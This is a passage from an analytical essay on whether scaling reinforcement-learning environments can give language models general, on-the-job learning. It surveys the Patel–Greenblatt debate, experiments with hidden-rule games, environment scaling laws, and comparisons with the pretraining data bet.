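Patel's remaining doubts were about long tasks in the real world, such as making Google more profitable this quarter, negotiating a trade deal or outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. A developer cannot put these in a container and run them 64 times. Patel expected this limit to matter more as AI systems took on longer tasks.

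He also pointed out that developers may not notice when transfer fails. OpenAI learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing partly by having people use it. An AI system designing its own successor would need similar feedback, but it could not quickly find out whether the successor would be good at running a business for a year.

Greenblatt replied that he expected wide training to transfer fairly well, and that developers could check this by keeping some environments out of training. He said they could also test a model on unfamiliar real work that takes a few days, and treat success as a sign that it would manage longer tasks. He also argued that an AI that was extremely good at research, chip design and robotics could transform the world without being any good at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns but without knowing how Parliament works.

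The last reply may well be right, and if AI can transform the world through research alone, it matters less whether AI learns politics on the job. But that leaves Patel's doubt about transfer unresolved. The reply about tasks lasting a few days is better, but it depends on a year in business being mostly a longer version of a week, and a manager seldom finds out within a week whether hiring someone was a mistake.

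The comment under Patel's essay acknowledged a related limit. A company could teach an AI many jobs faster than people learn them by sending out thousands of copies, gathering what they learned, building new environments and training again. But the AI could not learn to win a war this way, because the company cannot fight a thousand different wars.

Greenblatt and Patel disagree less about when AI will learn on the job as well as people do than about whether training in simulated environments can produce that ability. Greenblatt's median date for AI that beats people at any job, including jobs it has to learn after it starts, is around 2033. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level learning on the job in 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

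### Experts, methods and AI labour

Patel and Greenblatt also disagreed about what had made environments better. Patel credited an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that collects expert judgement. Greenblatt thought developers had mainly learned which environments to build and how to structure them, and now used huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He estimated that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a large difference to AI research.

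Patel pointed to how much Google was reportedly willing to pay for Mechanize, a company he had invested in. Greenblatt answered that labs spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data, so by the same reasoning computing power must matter far more. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5% of it. That is a good reply, but it also undermines his use of Google's offer, because the price of something does not show how much progress would remain without it. The offer is also a poor measure of the value of expert data because Mechanize's staff are engineers who know how to design tasks and graders, which is close to what Greenblatt means by better methods.

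Other evidence on how people build environments is mixed. Human quality control is a bottleneck, which supports Patel's view, but Echoverse and *Agent World Model* used automatic pipelines, which supports Greenblatt's. Neither project showed that its environments were good enough for a leading model.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment later published on Patel's website, examined a related question by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The experiment covered only small models and pretraining, and it did not test data written by experts. The results give Patel only limited support, because most of the gain came from better filtering of web text. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers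 could find many such improvements by trial and error.

In the debate, he described a more direct test in which one team would use the best current methods with very few human experts, and the other would use 2024 methods with a great many. He expected the first team to do quite well.

### Experiments with unfamiliar rules

Several groups have tested whether a model can learn to learn, mostly with games. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the two ways described above, with the same number of attempts per training update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three, for their method and the best ordinary method.

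| Environment | Ordinary, 1 attempt | Ordinary, 3 attempts | Sequential, 1 attempt | Sequential, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, the model trained on sequences did worse at first but much better by the third attempt, which is consistent with having learned to use early attempts to gather information. On two kinds of household chore it had not practised, it scored 81% and 50%, compared with 58% and 36% after ordinary training. But those chores were set in the same simulated world as the training, and Jiang and colleagues claim generalization only to harder or fairly similar tasks.

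Lin and colleagues tested a larger jump between training and test tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. By the third attempt, it solved 55% of the mazes, up from 22% before training, and 59% of the Mastermind puzzles, up from 27%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games produced scores of 45% on the mazes and 21% on Mastermind.

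Mastermind is a lot like Wordle, since both give feedback on guesses about a hidden sequence. This similarity cannot fully explain the difference between the models, because the ordinary training also included Wordle and made the model slightly worse at Mastermind. Some of the difference may come from format, since only the model trained on sequences had practised reading a record of its own earlier attempts. The experiment used five training games and three attempts per puzzle, so it shows that learning to learn is possible on a small scale but not whether it grows with the number of environments.

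In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) used grid puzzles whose rules, unlike Mastermind's, are hidden from the model. The model draws a path across a grid, submits it, and receives feedback on which squares broke a rule. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 22 such games and tested it on 17 with new rules. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training. On four outside tests of skills such as breaking ciphers and designing experiments, it gained an average of 4.1 points. The transfer is encouraging because the outside tests look nothing like the grids, but the model still failed 93% of the levels. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve.

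When Ning and colleagues told models the rules of eight of the games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved its score from 60 to 98 out of 100, while the 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 8 to 10. The smaller model could barely use the rules even when it was given them. Small models may therefore be poorly suited to testing Greenblatt's idea, since training them to discover rules faster cannot help much. Opus 5 had trouble mainly with discovery, which this kind of training is supposed to improve.

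*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to office work. It pairs ordinary command-line tasks with versions changed so that the usual method no longer works. Standard reinforcement learning improved performance on both versions but left a significant gap between them. The paper directly supports varying the rules, because adding changed environments to the training improved results on new changed tasks, and some of the gain carried over to another command-line benchmark.

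Leading models already learn from experience to some extent. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work does not. Models and people played each game 5 or 10 times.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
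| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Human top 1 | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Human top 5 | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Li and colleagues selected the human groups by their best scores, which inflates the human results in the first column. The models improved about as much as these players did. When Opus 5 had no memory of earlier attempts, its score fell slightly over time, so the improvement with memory probably reflects learning. These results are evidence against any version of the dilemma in which models cannot learn after training. They do not show that varied environments produced the ability, since the developers have not said what they trained the models on. Some agents learned a rule but then failed to plan with it. In a game about a haunted inn, one worked out which rooms were safe for which guests but left a later guest with nowhere to sleep.

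The software around a model matters too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. *Schema* (2026) reports that on one level an agent that wrote its theory of the game as a program needed 279 actions, while one that kept its theory in prose needed 1,219. A developer may be able to provide some of the ability to learn on the job through better tools instead of more training.

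Ordinary work still looks much harder than these games. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a simulated bank whose policies the agent has to find out. Leading models succeeded on about 25% of its tasks, and on only about 40% when given the relevant documents. Learning the bank's rules faster would therefore prevent some failures, but most would remain.

### Results that would favour each side

A good test would use work in which each assignment teaches something useful for the next. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has suitable material: 120 series of five linked assignments, created by more than 50 industry experts and drawn from 89 professional roles. A lab could train one copy of a leading model in environments with fixed rules and another in environments whose rules keep changing, using the same amount of computing power for each. It could repeat this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments.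 The lab would then compare how much each copy improves between the first assignment and the fifth. It would also run both again with their memory erased between assignments, to separate what they learned during the series from skills they already had.

Greenblatt's view would gain a lot of support if the copy trained on changing rules improved faster in professions left out of its training, and if its advantage grew with the number of environments. Patel would be right to remain sceptical if more environments raised only the score on the first assignment, or if the copy learned faster only in professions the environments had covered.

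Five assignments still provide much less experience than a career at TSMC. The harder test of Greenblatt's view is whether a model keeps improving after its first few weeks in a job. By his own account, people working in a code base currently overtake models at that point.

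## How the environment bet compares with the pretraining data bet

Labs are already betting on reinforcement-learning environments, although Patel and Greenblatt have not settled their argument. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the labs' bet that models will develop general problem-solving skills if they practise millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments. Labs made a similar bet on text a few years earlier, and it worked.

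The earlier bet was that a model would become more capable in general as it got better at predicting text. Companies increased the text, the parameters and the computing power together. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the increase in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. Prediction error fell along curves that researchers had measured on smaller models, usually of the form

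error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *E* is the error that would remain however large both became. The curves did not show which skills would appear, but a wide range of them did. Hand-coded knowledge bases such as Cyc, begun in 1984, were an earlier attempt to cure brittleness by adding coverage, one written fact or rule at a time, and they never produced general ability.

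### Found text and manufactured environments

People had already written the text used in pretraining, for their own reasons and at their own expense. The text also needs no grader, because the model learns to predict the next word and the passage already contains it.

Kevin Lu, an AI researcher, argued in the 2025 essay *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet* that the internet mattered more to the success of pretraining than any particular model design. It supplied text on almost every subject and at every level of difficulty, and people kept adding to it because they found it useful. Reinforcement learning has no comparable source of data, and Lu thought researchers should look for one.

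Like pretraining data, some environments start from things people made for other purposes, such as old bug fixes and existing programs. But turning these into tasks takes more work. A web page is ready for pretraining after some filtering, whereas the SWE-rebench pipeline got usable tasks from less than 5% of the software changes it started with.

The existing text used for pretraining also covered subjects that nobody had planned to teach. Ord points out that for every area the developers had in mind, models were learning about thousands of others, such as fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. Someone who builds an environment has to think of the subject first, so Sutskever's worry about how people choose what to train on applies to environments but hardly at all to pretraining.

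One way around the problem is to apply reinforcement learning to the text itself. Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, calls the effort to scale many environments at once messy and complicated, and proposes that models learn to reason by predicting text from the web. The model would reason before each prediction and get a reward if the prediction was right, so the web would supply both the tasks and the answers. This would restore the breadth of pretraining, but a model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before predicting one would use roughly a thousand times as much computing power per token of text as ordinary pretraining does. It would also get no practice at acting, since a web page does not respond to what the model does.

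### The information in a grade

In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. Ord measures how much in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Early in pretraining, a token can convey up to about 16 bits, because any of tens of thousands of tokens might come next. Later, the model can guess most of the text, so a token conveys about 3 bits.

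A pass-or-fail grade comes only once per rollout. If the pass rate is *p*, the grade conveys on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At a pass rate of 50% this is exactly 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail grade can convey. At 2%, near the bottom of the range that environment builders look for, it is

0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits.

A success at that pass rate carries 5.6 bits of information because it is so unexpected, but only one rollout in 50 succeeds, and each of the other 49 grades carries almost no information.

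Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens on a task that takes a person about an hour and a half. A million tokens of pretraining text would convey about 3 million bits, while the grade for that rollout conveys at most one bit.

DeepSeek's figures allow a similar comparison for whole training runs. R1-Zero's 5.3 million grades for correctness could convey at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens could convey about 5.5 terabytes, 8 million times as much. Yet R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning, so bit counts are a poor measure of how much a model improves.

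Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader that gives partial credit can convey more than one bit. Some information is also worth much more than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom matters.

Beren Millidge at first found Ord's reasoning convincing, but then expanded the last of these caveats into a full reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He argues that every bit from a grader is about success at the task, whereas most of the bits in text are about incidental details of wording, which are noise for the task. In support, he notes that reinforcement learning can bring large gains in as few as ten updates, and that it works better than having a model imitate its own successful attempts, even though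 imitation provides a signal at every token. Millidge calls the explanation speculative and gives no measurements, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a useful update for mathematics takes up less than a kilobyte.

The reply explains how reinforcement learning can improve one skill so quickly, but it gives no reason to expect broad improvement. On Millidge's account, the training provides a strong signal for the rewarded tasks and none for any others, which is why skills are uneven. Ord expects the same weakness. He recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually interfered with learning another.

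Adding environments does not make each grade more informative. If a lab divided R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts among 10,000 environments, the grades in each could convey at most 530 bits, about as much as 180 tokens of text. That is far too little to teach a model the rules of a business, but it could be enough to select good working habits from those the model already has. A lab with a bigger budget can run many more rollouts, but longer tasks will use up much of the extra budget. Detailed knowledge would still have to come from pretraining or from what the model reads during a task.

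### Forecasting the returns

A lab could spend heavily on pretraining with some confidence because small runs predicted the results of large ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent in reinforcement learning and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve,

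*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*_mid ÷ *C*)^*B*),

where *C* is the computing power used so far, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the point at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice *C*_mid and 94% at four times *C*_mid.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training method and the model. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

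However, the test used 1,000 problems from the same collection of 53,000 mathematics problems as the training, and using more computing power meant going through that collection more times. The curve therefore predicts how much a model gains from more training on a fixed set of problems. It doesn't predict the gain from adding environments, which is what the labs are betting on.

The curves for pretraining had the same limitation, since researchers measured prediction error on text like the training text. It mattered less there because the text covered nearly everything people write about. The forecasts therefore applied, in effect, to a huge range of subjects, unlike a forecast for mathematics problems, which covers only mathematics.

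Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried to forecast results in other subjects as well. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. A curve that levels off and one that keeps rising often fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the copy trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while the other copy levelled off. A good fit early in training may therefore not be enough to tell whether results are near a ceiling.

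Two studies from October 2026 come closer to a law for the number of environments. In the first, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters while varying one ingredient of the training at a time. They defined error as −log(success rate) and fitted

error = *L*_∞ + *K* ÷ *D*^α,

where *D* is the amount of the ingredient and *L*_∞ is the error that no amount of it would remove. The last column of the table follows from their exponents.

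| What the developer doubles | Exponent α | Fall in removable error |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds (separate repositories, apps or websites) | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of a world with different tools or rules | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content, with the tools and rules unchanged | 0.07 | 5% |

This is the best evidence so far that breadth itself measurably improves performance. In one comparison on software tasks, training on 64 variants of a single repository gave a success rate of 18.0% on unfamiliar repositories, while training on eight variants of each of eight repositories gave 26.1% with the same number of environments and the same computing power. The results give less support to Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on changing the rules, because a new set of rules in an old world helped about as much as a new task. Mathematics was an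 exception. All the training took place in one world, and changing its structure had an exponent of 0.41.

The study also tested its formulas on a larger run than any used to fit them. The formulas predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the actual rate was 51.3%. But that run, at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, was only four times larger than the biggest one in the fit. The training that Barnett and colleagues envision would use about 8 million times as much compute. The software environments also came from just 11 repositories, and the researchers vouch for the ranking of the exponents but not their values.

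They also estimate that buying new worlds is the best use of money only while each costs no more than about $40, but a website replica costs about $20,000. The break-even price is probably far higher for a leading lab, since its rollouts cost much more, but the gap shows that a steep curve alone does not make environments worth buying.

In the second study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 generated tasks in 64 apps. With 64 to 512 tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from 8 apps. With 4,096 or more, using all 64 apps was clearly better. A formula that accounted for the variety of apps predicted the results of runs up to 16 times larger than those used to fit it. Its average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula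 that counted only tasks.

Those models learned by imitating a stronger one, so the formula may not apply to reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much to repeat for every selection. Variety may also matter less for larger models. Szot and colleagues compared two selections of 32,768 tasks, one more varied than the other. Averaged over four benchmarks, the advantage of the more varied selection was about 4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model had less room to improve, which may explain some of the difference.

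A universal scaling law for environments seems unlikely. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against scaling laws for arbitrary environments, after finding that the best result for a given amount of computing power did not follow one simple curve throughout training in the game Craftax. That result may not carry over from game-playing agents to language models. But environments also vary too much to be counted the way tokens are. One may be a sorting puzzle and another a copy of Slack, so a curve fitted to one collection may not hold for the next.

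### New skills or better use of old ones

Pretraining gives a model new abilities. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do this too. If it cannot, pretraining limits what any number of environments can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each of them many attempts at the same problems. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance is

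pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score for one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell steadily.

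Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average score for one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

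Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 such problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

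If this holds generally, environments can bring out what a model absorbed in pretraining but cannot add to it. A developer who wanted a new skill would need new text or a better teacher.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the job about once in 38,000 attempts, so even with 1,024 attempts it has less than a 3% chance of succeeding once. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will complete the job 37% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now do a job that was practically out of reach. Yue and colleagues tested models on problems that call for one written answer, and they name repeated interaction with an environment as one possible way past the limit.

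ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is the best-known counterevidence. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. On this view, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw comes partly from training that was too short or too uniform.

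Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. After the model was trained on mathematics, its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose for one attempt but fell for 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts. Coverage tended to grow where the base model had been weak, as ProRL also found.

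To see how training changed the way the model solved problems, they collected 16 answers from before training and 16 from after for each of 240 questions, and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that did not appear among the 16 earlier answers to that question. In one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

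This does not prove that training invented the faster method, because the base model may already have used it occasionally. A strategy used 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can solve a wider range of problems within a fixed number of attempts just by using rare strategies more often. Reinforcement learning therefore need not create new strategies to produce this gain, but it still could, since the proof assumes a fixed set of strategies.

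The same theory suggests how environments could help. In the long run, training favours the strategy *z* with the most support from similar training tasks,

support(*z*) = sum of the similarities between the new task and each training task that *z* solves.

Suppose a new task has a similarity of 0.2 to each of four mathematics tasks that only algebra solves, and 0.5 to one coding task that only exhaustive search solves. Algebra has a total support of 0.8 and search has 0.5, so training suppresses search, even if search is the only method that works on the new task. One more coding task like the first would raise the support for search to 1.0 and reverse the outcome. In the experiments, adding coding problems reversed the change in coverage on one coding benchmark. This is a good argument for varied environments, but it supports the weak claim more than the strong one, because the added environment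 has to resemble the task the model will face.

Some writers on AI forums make the stronger claim that only pretraining is general. In their view, pretraining gives a model moderate ability across many skills, and reinforcement learning adds much greater ability in the narrow skills it covers. They argue that learning from context cannot close the gaps, because it is only as strong as pretraining made it, so developers will have to keep finding and filling gaps by hand. The experiments contradict a strict version of this argument, since training on Zeng and colleagues' puzzles improved scores on outside benchmarks and Yin and colleagues' mathematics training improved chat. A milder version fits the evidence well, because the gains were usually much smaller outside the training domain than within it. The writers also acknowledge two possible solutions: models that can run this kind of training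 on themselves, and a form of reinforcement learning on ordinary text, like the one Morris proposes.

### Environments built by models

The stock of human text is finite, but models can keep building environments, and they should get better at it. Szot and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write all 64 of their apps, which had a median of 144 tools. After training on the full set, a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.4% to 77.0% on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark built by other researchers. Much of that gain may come from imitating a stronger model's solutions, but the generated apps let the stronger model produce useful demonstrations.

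Graders can also reward results that no person has ever produced. Ord expects models that learn from human text to improve more slowly as they near the top of the human range, because they run out of better examples to copy. DeepMind's Go-playing agents went straight past that range. FrontierCS 2 shows how this could work in programming. The benchmark established that an agent had beaten a paper's published code just by measuring how well each program performed, so nobody needed to know the better solution in advance.

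People still have to decide what counts as success, unless they leave that to a model too. Szot and colleagues' pipeline keeps a task only if the grader fails the untouched database and passes it after a solution program has run. This catches many mistakes, but the same model writes the instruction, the grader and the solution. If it takes "the cheapest flat" to mean the lowest nightly rate, when a customer would mean the lowest total price, all three can contain the same mistake, and the faulty task will pass the check.

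He and colleagues measured how much real training data can be replaced with generated data before performance suffers, keeping the total amount fixed. Performance fell 5% below the level for real data alone when generated environments made up about 90% of the total. The same drop occurred at 77% for generated tasks and 58% for generated recordings of attempts. They explain the difference by noting that running an environment's code checks it against something outside the model, whereas a recorded attempt reflects only the behavior of the model that made it. If they are right, environments are the safest part of training to have models generate.

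Generated environments can still run out of variety. The generator in that study could produce only 384 structurally different environments, so the researchers reused 116 structures in different worlds to reach the 500 that the formula required for the final test. Szot and colleagues' apps all belong to eight categories that people chose, such as shopping and fitness, and the researchers concede that the apps' contents lack the depth of a real person's long email chains. Generated environments also tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues list four collections in which the average length ranges from 127 to 4,557 lines of code, although the researchers warn that length does not measure complexity.

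Adapting environments to a model's current weaknesses may help more than generating them in bulk. *EnvHarness* (2026) compares three sources of practice for an agent that solves software problems. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.67% to 54.79% with 300 existing environments adapted in batches to its current abilities. It reached 52.13% with the same number of unmodified environments and 50.37% with ordinary generated ones. The agent learned by storing written lessons and looking them up later, so reinforcement learning might give different results. Still, the generated environments helped least, which suggests that an unlimited supply may not be enough on its own.

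Self-supply therefore removes much of the dependence on human data in some fields, but in others the graders still depend on it. A proof checker or a stopwatch can grade any number of new results without further human input. There is no similar test for whether a family will enjoy a holiday, so a model that writes a grader for that task has to guess what people want from what it learned in pretraining.

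### The case for each reading

Millidge gives the best reason to think that the labs are repeating the pretraining bet. He argues that pretraining does not generalize far either, and only seems to because predicting ordinary text involves an enormous number of small tasks, which leaves few requests that are really new to the model. If he is right, we should expect uneven skills from reinforcement learning that has mostly covered mathematics and code, and broader training should help as broader text did. The curves that He and colleagues measured look like an early version of the curves for text, with steady but shrinking returns to each new environment. The bet is also at an early stage, and someone who judged pretraining by GPT-1 would have badly underestimated it. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining.

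The argument that the two bets differ in kind starts with the breadth of web text. People wrote it in the course of almost everything they do, so a large sample included interests that no developer had thought of. Environments are not sampled from a population like that. A lab can build 10,000 of them without knowing what share of real work they represent, so smooth improvement on held-out environments may be a poor guide to performance on a customer's job. The environment bet also depends on the pretraining bet, because reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on language and code rather than from random numbers, and much of its effect is to select from what that model has learned. Past some point, a better base model may help more than another thousand environments.

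The lack of an existing population to draw on is a more serious difference than the cost of building environments or the small amount of information in a grade. Models are already making environments cheaper to build, and R1-Zero improved greatly from less than a megabyte of grades, but neither cheaper environments nor more rollouts will supply the subjects that nobody thought to include. Pretraining's success is a good reason to expect further gains from variety, but a weak reason to expect general skill to appear unplanned, as it did with text. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can keep improving a model after it has nothing left to copy, wherever a grader can recognise a better answer than anyone has written.
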